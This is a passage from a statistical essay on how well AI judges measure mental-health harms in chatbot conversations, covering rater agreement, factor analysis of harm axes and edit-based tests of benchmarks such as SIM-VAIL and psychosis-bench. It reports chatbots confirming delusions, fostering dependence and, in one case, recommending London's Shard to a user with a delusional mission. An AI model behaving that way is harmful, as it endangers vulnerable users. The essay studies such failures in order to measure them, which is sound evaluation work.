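| Confirms risk | 145 of 270 | 5 of 76 | 8 of 76 |
| Guides to human care | 134 of 270 | 10 of 75 | 4 of 75 |
| Follows AI boundaries | 37 of 270 | 9 of 76 | 12 of 76 |
| Detects potential risk and supportive conversation, combined | 6 of 540 | 1 of 153 | 1 of 153 |

The chatbots almost never missed the risk altogether or blamed the user, so the apparent near-perfect agreement in the last row can't show whether the judge would notice these failures.

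The same gap affects the judges' sensitivity, the share of cases rated "high potential for harm" by the clinical consensus that the judge also rated that way. Sensitivity ranged from 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.9% for GPT-5.2, so each judge missed between 16 and 24 of the 106 serious failures. At most three of the 106 can have come from the two dimensions in the last row. Missing about a fifth of serious failures is a bigger concern for a safety test than an alpha of 0.81 suggests.

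All six clinicians worked for the same company, trained together on the rubric and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley acknowledges that this may have inflated their agreement. Measuring agreement among outside clinicians who had only the written rubric would be a harder test, and more relevant to others who want to use the rubric.

### One rating out of thirteen

SIM-VAIL's human check involved more clinicians but provides weaker evidence. Weilnhammer and colleagues recruited 27 doctors online, 24 of them in the UK. Of the ten who gave a specialty, six were family doctors, three were non-specialists and one was an anaesthetist. The doctors gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges, each consisting of one message from a simulated user and the chatbot's reply.

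The raters scored only how realistic the user's message was and how concerning the reply was from a mental health perspective. They did not check SIM-VAIL's other 12 mental health axes, which include dependence, belief reinforcement and enabling self-harm. A judge that could spot a bad reply but couldn't tell whether it fostered dependence or glorified mania could have matched the raters' scores just as well. "Clinically validated" therefore fairly describes at most the concern rating, whose definition covers most of the other axes.

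The judge's scores for overall concern correlated at 0.49 with a doctor's. When two doctors rated the same exchange, their scores correlated at 0.41 across 104 exchanges, with an ICC of 0.31. The researchers subtracted each doctor's average before calculating the correlations, so neither correlation reflects differences in how harsh the doctors were. They also picked exchanges evenly from across the judge's scale, which makes sense when clinicians' time is scarce but tends to produce a higher correlation than a sample in which most replies are harmless.

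These doctors were also checking Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored single exchanges, whereas the study's main results came from Claude Opus 4.5, which scored whole conversations. The human ratings of whole conversations all came from the paper's first author, a psychiatrist who had helped write the simulated users. He scored 270 conversations for overall concern, and the ICC between his scores and Opus's was 0.73. Weilnhammer and colleagues call this strong absolute agreement, but the version they report, ICC(3,1), ordinarily ignores any constant difference between two raters.

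AI judges agreed with each other much better. Scores from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 correlated at 0.91 on a summary of the 13 axes, and when the researchers reworded the rubric, the median ICC between versions was 0.96. These figures rule out erratic scoring, but a judge could still consistently measure the wrong thing, like the one described earlier that scored affection as dependence.

### Correcting for unreliable raters

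Disagreement between the doctors limits how well any judge can match them. If the correlation of 0.41 between two doctors is the reliability of one doctor's rating, even a judge that perfectly captured the doctors' shared view would correlate with a single doctor at only √0.41, or about 0.64.

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a correction for this in 1904. To estimate how strongly two measures would correlate without random error, divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

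corrected r = r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

For SIM-VAIL, this gives 0.49 / √0.41, or about 0.77, if the judge is assumed to be perfectly reliable. Assuming a lower reliability raises the figure, for example to 0.81 at a reliability of 0.9.

The 0.77 is an estimate of how well the judge would correlate with the average rating from a very large group of similar doctors. It supports the claim that much of the mismatch between the judge and any one doctor comes from noise in that doctor's rating. But the correction doesn't make the judge's scores more accurate, and it doesn't apply to the 12 axes the doctors never rated.

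The estimate is also imprecise. With only 104 exchanges, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between doctors runs from roughly 0.24 to 0.56, which alone would put the corrected figure anywhere from 0.66 to 1. The formula also assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the doctors'. If a warm tone makes both the judge and the doctors too lenient, 0.49 is already too high and the correction inflates it further.

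Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude from the 0.49 and 0.41 that the automated ratings are at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement. This is a low standard, because a comparison between two doctors contains both doctors' random errors, while a comparison with the judge contains only one doctor's. On the same assumptions, a judge would match a second doctor if it correlated at only 0.64 with the doctors' shared view. The difference between 0.49 and 0.41 is also well within the margin of error.

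More ratings per exchange would have helped more than more exchanges. If one doctor's rating has reliability R, the average of k doctors' ratings has reliability

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With R at 0.41, it takes six doctors to reach 0.8. In the SIM-VAIL study, 270 of the 375 exchanges had a single rating.

### Agreement differs from axis to axis

Sharma and colleagues checked Claude Opus 4.5's ratings on all seven of their disempowerment axes, but against only one person's labels. This person rated 50 English conversations from users who had given feedback on Claude, a sample that included extra conversations an earlier classifier had rated severe. Across the 350 labels, the model gave exactly the same rating 74.3% of the time and came within one level 96.3% of the time.

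The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because there are only four levels, so two raters choosing at random would land within one level of each other 62.5% of the time. Sharma and colleagues don't correct either figure for chance. If both raters used the four levels equally often, 74.3% exact agreement would give a kappa of about 0.66. If both rated 70% of cases "none" and spread the rest evenly across the other three levels, kappa would be about 0.46. Without a second human labeller, nobody can estimate how much of the disagreement was the labeller's own error.

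Exact agreement was highest for authority projection, attachment, and reliance and dependency, and lower for action distortion potential. This is plausible because users who depend on Claude to get through the day will often say so, while rating action distortion requires judging which of a user's decisions involve their values. But with 50 labels per axis, each percentage has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the ranking is tentative.

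The study also has classifiers for actualised disempowerment, such as a user expressing regret after sending a message that Claude had drafted. The researchers adjusted the prompts for these classifiers until the output matched their own view of a handful of examples. This is a reasonable way to write a prompt, but it doesn't test the prompt independently. For value judgements, the researchers found no positive examples.

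Agreement figures for individual axes matter because pooling can hide the fact that raters agree no more than chance predicts. For example, two raters might each mark "encourages dependence" as present in 90% of conversations and "enables self-harm" as present in 10%, but choose the conversations at random. They would agree 82% of the time on each axis, exactly as chance predicts, so kappa would be zero for both. If an analyst pooled the two axes, each rater would have marked "present" half the time. Expected agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.64, only because both raters think dependence is more common.

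ImpactBench's 0.667 pools many behaviours and VERA-MH's 0.77 pools five dimensions, so neither shows how well raters agree on a particular axis, though neither is necessarily inflated to this extent. Bentley also calculated alpha for each dimension and found that it varied, with wider confidence intervals.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), a panel of AI judges and 151 people recruited online rated the same 300 responses from 25 language models on five traits. The correlation between the judges' and the people's ratings varied widely by trait, from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, which covers refusals and caution. These are traits rather than harms, and the raters were not clinicians. But deference, which includes withholding judgement and treating the user's instructions as fixed, is closely related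 to sycophancy.

Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the gap. The average human ratings had an ICC of 0.20 for deference and 0.43 for guardedness. Applying Spearman's correction, again assuming a perfectly reliable judge, raises the correlations to about 0.31 for deference and 0.91 for guardedness. The AI judges also agreed less with each other about deference, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.83 for guardedness. Contreras suggests that what counts as deferring depends on unstated conversational norms. The same could easily be true of dependence, since people differ on whether "I'm always here for you" is kind or a way to keep the user coming back.

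Agreement between judges and people rose when Contreras averaged each of the 25 models' ratings over many responses, reaching 0.38 for deference and 0.78 for guardedness. A judge can therefore be good enough to rank chatbots on an axis but too noisy to flag individual conversations.

### Agreement for the wrong reason

Raters can also agree because they respond to the same irrelevant feature. Contreras's AI judges and human raters agreed moderately about which models were verbose, a trait the study defines by disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers. But the judges came close to simply measuring length, since their ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings.

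*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well irrelevant features can predict the labels that researchers use to check AI judges. It applied rules based only on a text's surface form, not its claims, to five public sets of these labels. On pairs of responses, the rules reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. They matched 67.4% of the votes in MT-Bench, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers.

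Guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, so the rules' 67.4% agreement with the labels corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.35. The rules are a poor substitute for a judge, but they undermine the inference from agreement to validity, because a judge could match some of these labels without understanding the answers.

Such a shortcut can be hard to remove. To control for length, RewardBench, another of the five sets, required the preferred response to be no longer than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues found that this reversed the problem, since choosing the shorter response was now correct for 59.7% of pairs.

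MT-Bench and RewardBench mostly test the general quality of answers, so the percentages don't carry over to harm scores. The rules also did much worse when applied to one response at a time, which is how most harm judges score conversations. That is somewhat reassuring, but harm ratings may have their own shortcuts. SIM-VAIL's doctors didn't know which vulnerability each simulated user had, but they could read the user's message. If a message about being followed makes any reply look more alarming, the doctors and the judge could agree without paying much attention to the chatbot's reply. A simple test would be to show some raters only the user's message and ask them to guess the score.

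A developer could likewise check how well reply length or the number of affectionate words predicts the clinicians' ratings. Accurate predictions wouldn't always indicate a problem. A rule that looks for a crisis line's phone number might predict ratings on VERA-MH's "guides to human care" well, because giving one is part of the rubric. A more direct test is to edit a conversation so that only the harm changes and see whether the rating changes too.

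A judge's own scores need to be reliable, since random error limits how strongly they can correlate with anything else, including what later happens to users. It is less clear that clinicians must agree with each other for the judge to be valid. Their agreement is usually considered necessary, though not sufficient, and Bentley calls it an essential component of validity for automated benchmarks because it creates the standard against which the judge is compared. This is right for a developer who uses clinicians as the standard, but a judge could in principle track harm more closely than clinicians do, as thermometers eventually tracked heat more closely than people could by touch.

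Poor reliability can also make one harm look like two. If "attachment" and "reliance" were two names for the same harm, and ratings of each had a reliability of 0.41 with unrelated errors, the two axes would correlate at only 0.41. A developer might take this low correlation as evidence that the axes are distinct.

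## How many distinct harms do the scores contain?

SIM-VAIL's 13 mental health axes have 78 pairwise correlations, too many to interpret one by one. Principal component analysis and factor analysis summarise these correlations with fewer dimensions. If one or two dimensions account for most of the variation in the scores, it is hard to justify calling the axes 13 distinct harms.

### Components and factors

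Principal component analysis (PCA) usually starts by rescaling every axis to a variance of 1, so that 13 axes have a total variance of 13. The first component is the weighted sum of the axes that varies most across conversations, with the squared weights adding up to 1. The second is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as axes. A component's variance is called its eigenvalue. For two axes that correlate at 0.6, the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, so the first component explains 80% of the variance.

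PCA produces a full set of components from any data, including random numbers. It also makes the components uncorrelated by construction, so finding a second component that is uncorrelated with the first is not evidence of two independent harms.

Factor analysis starts from a model of where the scores come from. The score on axis i is

xᵢ = λᵢ₁f₁ + λᵢ₂f₂ + … + eᵢ

The f's are the underlying factors, each λ (a loading) is how strongly the axis depends on a factor, and eᵢ is everything else, including random error and anything peculiar to that axis. With a single factor, this is the reflective model described earlier. Kearns points out that PCA amounts to the same model without the error term. PCA therefore mixes each axis's random error and peculiarities into the components, while factor analysis is meant to separate them out. The two methods often give similar results when there are many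 strongly correlated axes, but only the factor model implies a testable claim about what causes the correlations.

The analyst still has to decide how many factors to keep. One method is parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965. The analyst generates random data with as many rows and columns as the real data, and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than the corresponding eigenvalues from the random data. Kearns used this method on the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 reasoning tasks and kept five factors.

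Another approach is to compare how well models with different numbers of factors predict held-out scores, as Stewart and colleagues did with HarmBench. Factors that only describe noise usually don't improve these predictions. Kearns hid each of the 19 tasks in turn and tried to predict the best-performing models' scores on it. A factor model that accounted for model size had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for PCA, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

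These methods are exploratory, since any axis may load on any factor. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher first commits to a structure by setting some loadings to zero. For example, a researcher might specify that dependence and avoidance load only on a "relational harm" factor, while self-harm and risky action load only on a "dangerous action" factor. If dependence correlates more with risky action than with avoidance, the model will fit badly. Because the data can contradict the structure, a confirmatory analysis is a much better test of claims about which axes measure which harms.

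### One large component and several small ones

Weilnhammer and colleagues applied PCA to the 13 axes across all 810 SIM-VAIL conversations. The eigenvalues below are the reported shares of variance multiplied by 13.

| Component | Share of variance | Eigenvalue | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.4% | 8.1 | Concerning behaviour, belief reinforcement, sycophancy and risky action, as opposed to therapeutic quality |
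| 2 | 8.5% | 1.1 | Harm to others and stigma, as opposed to dependence and avoidance |
| 3 | 7.6% | 0.99 | Harm to self, as opposed to harm to others |
| 4 | 6.3% | 0.82 | Relational harms |
| 5 | 5.6% | 0.72 | Medical advice |

Therapeutic quality is reversed here so that high scores are bad on every axis. If every pair of axes then had the same correlation, r, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + 12r, and a value of 8.1 would require r to be about 0.59. The actual correlations are not all equal, because equal correlations would give each of the other 12 components an eigenvalue of only 0.41.

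The methods section does not describe a test of how many components to keep. None of the three reviewers in the published *Peer Review File* asked for one, and the second reviewer accepted that the study had found a "risk space" with several distinct directions.

The published figures allow a rough version of the test. In random data with 13 axes and 810 conversations, the two largest eigenvalues are both close to 1.2. SIM-VAIL's second eigenvalue is 1.1, so standard parallel analysis would keep only the first component. This comparison is arguably too strict, because the eigenvalues must add up to 13 and the first is 8.1, which leaves only 4.9 for the other 12. It would be fairer to compare those 12 with eigenvalues from simulated data that contain one general factor. If that factor affected all the axes equally, the second eigenvalue in the simulated data would be at most about 0.5, and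 four of SIM-VAIL's smaller components exceed that.

The ratings therefore probably contain more than one dimension, but they may not contain several well-defined harms. An axis unrelated to all the others would produce a component with an eigenvalue of exactly 1, whether it measured a separate harm or was just noisy. Three of the four smaller components fall below 1, and the fifth component seems to reflect mainly the medical advice axis. Unless several axes correlate, no one can separate a shared factor from the peculiarities of one rating.

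The rating of overall concern correlates at 0.97 with the first component, partly because it is one of the 13 axes that make up the component. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite the rating's strong correlation with the main components as a reason to use it as their broad measure of risk. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) avoided this overlap in its factor analysis of an AI judge's ratings of chatbot answers by leaving out the judge's overall score.

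But this circularity doesn't explain the size of the first component. If the 0.97 is an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, removing overall concern would still leave a first component that explained at least 60% of the variance in the other 12 axes. Removing therapeutic quality, the other overall rating, would probably lower the figure a little more. Anyone can check these estimates using the public scores.

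The 62.4% figure depends on which axes the developers chose, because PCA on rescaled scores gives every axis equal weight. If they had added five more axes about flattery, the first component would probably have explained more of the variance. The overlap between sycophancy and belief reinforcement will have the same effect.

### Two readings of the same result

Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that risk is "multivariate rather than monolithic". Their main evidence is that the kind of harm varied with the simulated user. Conversations with users who had mania or psychosis tended towards the harm-to-others end of the second component, while those with users who had depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment tended towards the relational end. Chatbots did more to enable self-harm in conversations with depressed users who wanted the chatbot to glorify their suffering.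 The researchers suggest that reducing one harm could worsen another, for example if a more empathetic chatbot enabled fewer dangerous acts but encouraged more dependence.

The statistical test behind this claim compared users' average positions on the first two components together, so it could give a significant result even if users differed only in how bad their conversations were overall. The plotted positions on the second component are better evidence that the type of harm also differed.

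On the other reading, the scores mostly reflect one general factor, and the differences between types of harm are small by comparison. Both readings could be true, just as schoolchildren who do well in one subject tend to do well in others, yet some are better at languages than at maths. The same paper uses the first component as its main one-dimensional summary of risk, which makes sense only if the general factor is large.

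The source of the general dimension matters more. The harms could really occur together, the judge's scoring could make them appear to, or the correlation could result from combining safe and unsafe chatbots in one analysis.

### Harms that occur together

The general factor could be the chatbot's readiness to agree with users, suggested earlier as a possible basis for a composite score. If so, it is a real property of the chatbot's behaviour, and training the chatbot to agree less readily could reduce several harms at once.

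On psychosis-bench, Au Yeung and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between delusion confirmation and harm enablement. They suggest that a model has to recognise delusional thinking before it can recognise that a request is harmful. In one script, the user writes about needing a "higher perspective" and then asks for London's tallest buildings with public access. After encouraging the user's sense of mission for several turns, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended the Shard. A model that had identified the delusion earlier might also have identified the purpose of the question.

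The scripts make it hard to separate the two harms, though. Every harmful request grows out of a delusion, so a model that complies will often also confirm the delusion. No script has a deluded user asking for something harmless, or a user without delusions asking for something dangerous. Disguising the delusion and the intent also raised both scores, from 0.76 to 1.07 for delusion confirmation and from 0.56 to 0.82 for harm enablement, so some of the correlation could reflect how difficult the scripts are.

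### Harms that one judge links

One judge gave both scores on psychosis-bench, and one judge rated each SIM-VAIL conversation on every axis. If a judge's overall impression of a conversation influences each rating (a halo effect), the ratings will correlate more strongly than the harms themselves do.

AI judges can produce very high correlations between criteria that ought to differ. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four AI judges compare chatbots' answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The instructions told the judges not to mix the criteria, but most pairs of criteria still had rank correlations above 0.93. Scoring one criterion at a time changed the scores a lot but didn't change the chatbots' ranking. Feuer and colleagues infer that asking for all the scores at once didn't cause the high correlations. This doesn't quite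 follow, because the ranking could stay the same even if the correlations between criteria fell.

*Style Outweighs Substance* reports a different structure for the same question set and five criteria, using GPT-4o as the judge. Three factors explained about 64% of the variance. Scores for correctness, completeness and style tended to rise and fall together, while the factors accounted for only 4% of the variance in safety. GPT-4o may have scored safety independently of the other criteria, or few of the questions may have raised a safety issue. Either way, the number of dimensions seems to depend on the judge and the method of analysis as well as the material.

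High correlations alone can't establish a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, warns that raw correlations between criteria mostly reflect real differences between essays, since a good writer tends to do well on several criteria. Correlations of about 0.6 also occur outside ratings of harm. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), five criteria for judging AI agents' work correlated at 0.45 to 0.74, averaging about 0.60. The paper suggests that two or three factors explain these correlations, but leaves a formal factor analysis for later. One factor might be enough, because an average correlation of 0.60 among five criteria means the first principal component explains at least 68% of the variance.

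A second judge helps establish the number of distinct harms only if researchers analyze its ratings separately. Weilnhammer and colleagues instead applied the component weights from Claude Opus 4.5's ratings to GPT-5.2's. The resulting correlation of 0.91 shows that the two judges rank conversations similarly on Claude's first component, but not whether GPT-5.2's ratings would have produced the same five components.

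### Pooling safe and unsafe chatbots

Scores on different axes may rise together across chatbots but be unrelated within each chatbot, as with the flattering chatbot described earlier. An invented example shows this with two chatbots that have four conversations each, rated from 1 to 10.

| Chatbot | Dependence ratings | Delusion ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 1, 3 |
| Reckless | 6, 6, 8, 8 | 6, 8, 6, 8 |

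Within each chatbot, the correlation is exactly zero, so knowing that a conversation encouraged dependence doesn't help predict whether it also fed a delusion. But across all eight conversations, the correlation is 0.86, and the first principal component would explain 93% of the variance.

If b is the share of each axis's variance that lies between chatbots, the pooled correlation is

r = b × r(between) + (1 − b) × r(within)

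Here r(between) is the correlation between the chatbots' averages, and r(within) is the correlation within each chatbot, averaged over chatbots. In the example, b is 0.86, r(between) is 1 and r(within) is 0.

This formula lets us check how much pooling models affects the published results. On psychosis-bench, the average scores of the eight models correlate at about 0.90. The means and standard deviations in Au Yeung and colleagues' paper imply that roughly a third of the variance is between models. If their correlation of 0.77 was calculated across the 128 conversations and can be treated as an ordinary correlation, the correlation within a model must be about 0.7. Pooling therefore explains little of the 0.77 correlation, and the scripts and the judge are more likely causes.

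In SIM-VAIL, about 30% of the variance in overall concern lies between chatbots, judging by the statistics that Weilnhammer and colleagues report. If the other axes are similar, pooling chatbots could produce a correlation of at most 0.30 between axes that are unrelated within each chatbot. A correlation of 0.59 would require a within-chatbot correlation of at least 0.4.

But the analysis also pooled 30 user profiles, which account for about 33% more of the variance in overall concern. Some profiles may make every harm more likely, just as some chatbots do. Chatbots and profiles together account for about 63% of the variance, so differences among them could in principle produce the entire average correlation. An analyst could test this by subtracting each chatbot's average and each profile's average from the scores on every axis before calculating the correlations.

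Kearns similarly adjusted for model size, because larger language models do better on most tasks, which makes the task scores correlate. When he removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34 out of a total of 19. A large first dimension remained, but differences in size had inflated it. Differences in the amount of safety training chatbots have had might also inflate the first dimension of harm scores.

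Correlations within a single chatbot can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 for overall concern on a scale that starts at 1, so its ratings hardly vary and can't correlate much with anything. The between-chatbot correlation is also useful, and one pooled figure can't replace the two separate correlations. A company choosing which chatbot to deploy needs to know whether one that encourages dependence also tends to feed delusions, while a safety team searching one chatbot's logs needs to know whether a conversation with one problem is likely to have the other.

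Statistics about judges have the same weakness. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that a reliability coefficient depends partly on which samples the judge scored. It criticises a published comparison for treating this coefficient as a measure of the judge's ability. Adding a very unsafe chatbot to a test could make the axes look more consistent even if the judge stayed the same.

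### Scenarios that create separate components

Test design can also split a single disposition into several components. Suppose two chatbots differ only in how readily they comply with users, and they are tested with one simulated user who wants closeness and another who wants the chatbot to glorify mania.

| Chatbot | What the user wants | Dependence | Glorification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Closeness | 9 | 3 |
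| Compliant | Glorification | 3 | 9 |
| Cautious | Closeness | 3 | 1 |
| Cautious | Glorification | 1 | 3 |

For either user, the compliant chatbot scores three times as high as the cautious one on both axes, so one tendency explains all the differences between the chatbots. But across the four conversations, the two axes correlate at −0.11, and PCA would return two components, explaining 56% and 44% of the variance. The second component comes from what the users asked for, though an analyst might mistake it for a second problem with the chatbots.

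SIM-VAIL's smaller components may partly reflect its design, because its six kinds of request match six of its axes. For example, its second component separates dependence and avoidance from harm to others, and some of the simulated users sought closeness or reassurance while others wanted help with risky acts. Developers can still use the finding that different users elicit different harms to learn where a chatbot fails, but it is weaker evidence that the chatbot has several independent failings.

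In the same dataset, pooling can enlarge the first component while scenario design adds smaller ones, so the number of components in a pooled analysis is a poor estimate of the number of distinct harms.

### A general factor alongside specific ones

A bifactor model allows for both a general tendency and separate harms. Each axis loads on a general factor G and on one group factor S, which it shares with only a few other axes:

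xᵢ = gᵢG + sᵢS + eᵢ

In the usual version, all the factors are uncorrelated. For harm scores, G might be a readiness to go along with the user, while one group factor covers relational harms and another covers dangerous actions. An analyst can then ask how much of a composite score reflects G. The answer is a statistic called omega hierarchical:

ωₕ = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the total score

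Suppose six axes fall into two groups of three, and each axis has a general loading of 0.7 and a group loading of 0.4. If each axis is scaled to a variance of 1, its error variance is 1 − 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.35. The general factor contributes (6 × 0.7)² = 17.64 to the variance of the total, the two group factors contribute 2.88, and error contributes 2.10. Omega hierarchical is 17.64 / 22.62, or 0.78, so the total mainly measures the general factor.

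If a developer combined the three relational axes into a separate "relational harm score", it would mostly measure the general tendency again. The general factor would account for 64% of the score's variance, the relational factor for only 21%, and error for 15%.

Calculating omega hierarchical for SIM-VAIL requires knowing how the loadings divide between general and group factors, which can't be worked out from the shares of variance alone. Omega hierarchical also depends on the number of axes. If all 13 axes had one common cause and correlated at 0.59, omega hierarchical for their sum would be about 0.95, even though the general factor would explain only 59% of the variance in each axis.

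A serious drawback of bifactor models is that they tend to fit almost any data. Each axis loads on both the general factor and a group factor, so the group factors can absorb small leftover correlations, including those caused by similar wording or a few odd conversations. A bifactor model can therefore fit well even if no general tendency exists. For example, dependence might lead users to confide their delusions, and the delusions might lead to dangerous requests. The three harms would correlate because each makes the next more likely, but a bifactor model could still represent the correlations with a general factor.

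The usual safeguards only partly solve this problem. The Akaike information criterion, a common measure for comparing models, is 2d − 2 ln(L), where d is the number of estimated parameters, L is the model's maximum likelihood, and lower values are better. It penalises extra parameters, but two models with the same number of parameters can differ in how many patterns they can fit. A harder test is to estimate the loadings from some chatbots and user profiles, then check whether those same loadings predict the correlations in others.

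Even a general factor that survives this test could be misinterpreted. Kearns describes a study in which Ilić and Gignac tried to sort language model benchmarks into abilities from a theory of human intelligence. They couldn't get an acceptable fit, and settled on a general factor plus one narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. This model fit well, and they called the general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variance, "artificial general ability". Kearns suspects it largely reflects model size. A general factor in harm ratings could likewise reflect agreeableness, weak safety training or the judge's overall impression, and the factor model could fit equally well in each case.

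A strong general factor wouldn't make the separate axes redundant. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* found that each of its five correlated criteria still added information to the decision to accept or reject a piece of work, and that three did so mainly by blocking work that fell below a threshold. For harm scores, the rare conversations where the axes disagree may matter most. If a chatbot is warm, sensible and honest in 999 conversations and describes a suicide method in the thousandth, that conversation will barely affect the correlations, but a safety team needs the self-harm axis to find it.

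## Does a change in one harm move only its own score?

Two harm scores can rise together because chatbots cause both harms at once, or because the judge's rating of one harm influences its rating of the other. To find out which, a tester can edit a chatbot's reply to change only how much it encourages dependence, then have the judge score both versions on every axis. Only the dependence score should change. If the delusion score changes too, the cause is the judge, because the words about the delusion are the same in both versions.

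### The ideal grid

Repeating this for every harm produces a grid with a row for each harm changed and a column for each score. Each entry can be an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen reply with the harm turned up scores higher than a randomly chosen reply with it turned down, counting a tie as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. If three high-harm replies score 4, 7 and 9, and three low-harm replies score 1, 2 and 4, the high-harm reply scores higher in eight of the nine pairs and ties in the other, so the AUC is 8.5/9, or 0.94.

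For three distinct axes and a good judge, the grid would look like this:

| Harm changed in the reply | Dependence score | Delusion score | Self-harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Delusions | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Self-harm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

A judge that rated only how bad each reply looked overall could do just as well on the diagonal, but it would produce about 0.98 in all nine cells. Evidence that the axes are distinct therefore has to come from the six cells off the diagonal.

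AUC also ignores the size of a change. If turning up dependence raised every delusion rating from 1 to 2 on a ten-point scale, the AUC for that cell would be 1, the same as if the ratings had risen from 1 to 10. A tester should also report the average change in points, since a small spillover may not matter in practice.

### SIM-VAIL's version of the test

Weilnhammer and colleagues gave Grok-4 the first user message from each SIM-VAIL conversation. For each of the 13 mental health axes, they asked it for one reply that would score 1 and another that would score 10, and included the rubric's description of the axis in the prompt. They chose Grok-4 because it had the weakest guardrails of the nine chatbots they studied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored the replies on all 13 axes. The median AUC was 0.98 when the scored axis was the one the replies targeted.

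This is useful evidence about the 12 axes that the study's doctors never rated, but the test was easy because Grok-4 wrote its replies from the same descriptions that Claude used to score them. If a description mentions exclusive reliance, Grok-4 can write about exclusive reliance and Claude can look for it. Success shows that the two models read the description the same way, without showing that the description captures what a clinician would call dependence. The test also compared only the two ends of the scale, but a developer choosing between two fairly safe chatbots needs a judge that can tell a 2 from a 4.

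The study charts the 156 off-diagonal cells but summarizes only the diagonal, with a median. That median supports the claim that each axis responds to its own harm, but it doesn't measure how much each axis responds to the other harms.

High values off the diagonal wouldn't necessarily be errors by the judge either. The prompt named one axis but did not tell Grok-4 to hold the others constant, so a reply written to encourage as much dependence as possible may also flatter the user and agree with their delusions. High scores on those axes would then be correct. Someone would have to read the replies to find out, and Weilnhammer and colleagues don't describe a human check at this step.

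Some cells should be far from chance anyway. Nearly every harm should raise the rating of overall concern and lower the rating of therapeutic quality, which would push the AUCs in the therapeutic quality column below 0.5. Advice on stalking someone should raise both risky action and harm to others, because the rubric lists stalking under both. The tester therefore needs to write down the expected grid before seeing the results. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) took this approach with ratings of text quality. It listed the criteria whose ratings each edit should change, including any broader criterion that covered the targeted one. Ratings on the other criteria were supposed to stay the same.

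Weilnhammer and colleagues also checked whether each manipulation moved the scores in the direction predicted by their principal component analysis. On the plane of the first two components, the median cosine similarity between the predicted and actual directions was 0.9, an angle of about 26 degrees. Differences between chatbots can't explain this result, since all the replies came from Grok-4. But several axes point towards the same end of the first component, so a manipulation of one would probably align well with the others too. The plane also leaves out 29% of the variance, including most of what sets medical advice apart. A better test would compare how well each manipulation aligned with its own axis and with the other 12.

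In another experiment, the researchers took conversations that had turned concerning and rewrote the user's message just before that point to be calmer. The chatbot's new reply scored much lower for concern. This shows that the scores respond to what happens in the conversation, but a calmer user gives the chatbot less opportunity for almost any harm, so the experiment can't show whether each harm's score moves independently. The judge also saw the rewritten message, which may have made the reply look safer. Scoring the original reply after the calmer message would show how much of the drop came from the judge seeing a calmer user.

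### Small edits and steady judges

Chen and colleagues offer a harder test, in which a small edit changes the thing the judge is supposed to measure. They describe a judge by two probabilities:

S = P(verdict stays the same, given an edit that should not change it)

R = P(verdict changes, given an edit that should change it)

S is the judge's invariance, or specificity, and R is its sensitivity. Chen and colleagues prove that neither limits the other. They consider a judge that responds to the two kinds of edit at random, with separately chosen probabilities, so any combination of S and R is possible. For example, a judge that returned the same verdict for every text would have a perfect S of 1 and an R of 0. S and R may still be related among the judges people actually use, because the proof only shows which combinations are possible.

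An edit should change the verdict on some axes but not others. If the chatbot is edited to tell the man from the earlier example that he doesn't need his sister, its dependence rating should change but its delusion rating should not. This edit therefore tests R on the dependence axis and S on the delusion axis. A grid with a row for each axis's edits and a column for each axis's rating would have R on the diagonal and 1 − S everywhere else.

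In their own experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether a judge notices when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it stronger, for example by deleting "may". Control edits changed the formatting, word order or register. Three annotators labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. The researchers kept the 342 pairs where the majority label matched the edit's purpose and the annotators agreed well enough on that type of edit.

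Seven AI judges then graded the sentences. To compare them fairly, the researchers turned each judge's grades into verdicts using a cut-off that kept S at 0.90 or above. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes they should have caught. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R (0.561) and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest (0.093). All seven were better at detecting wider scope than greater strength, and on average they caught only 21% of deleted hedges.

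Deleted hedges matter for harm scores too. "They might be watching you" and "they are watching you" differ by one hedge, but to someone with paranoid beliefs, the first could express doubt and the second could confirm the belief. Nobody has shown that harm judges miss such changes as often. Most of the seven judges were small, cheap models, and a judge could have lowered its grade without crossing the cut-off. But if harm judges do miss these changes, a test that compares only scores of 1 and 10 wouldn't detect it.

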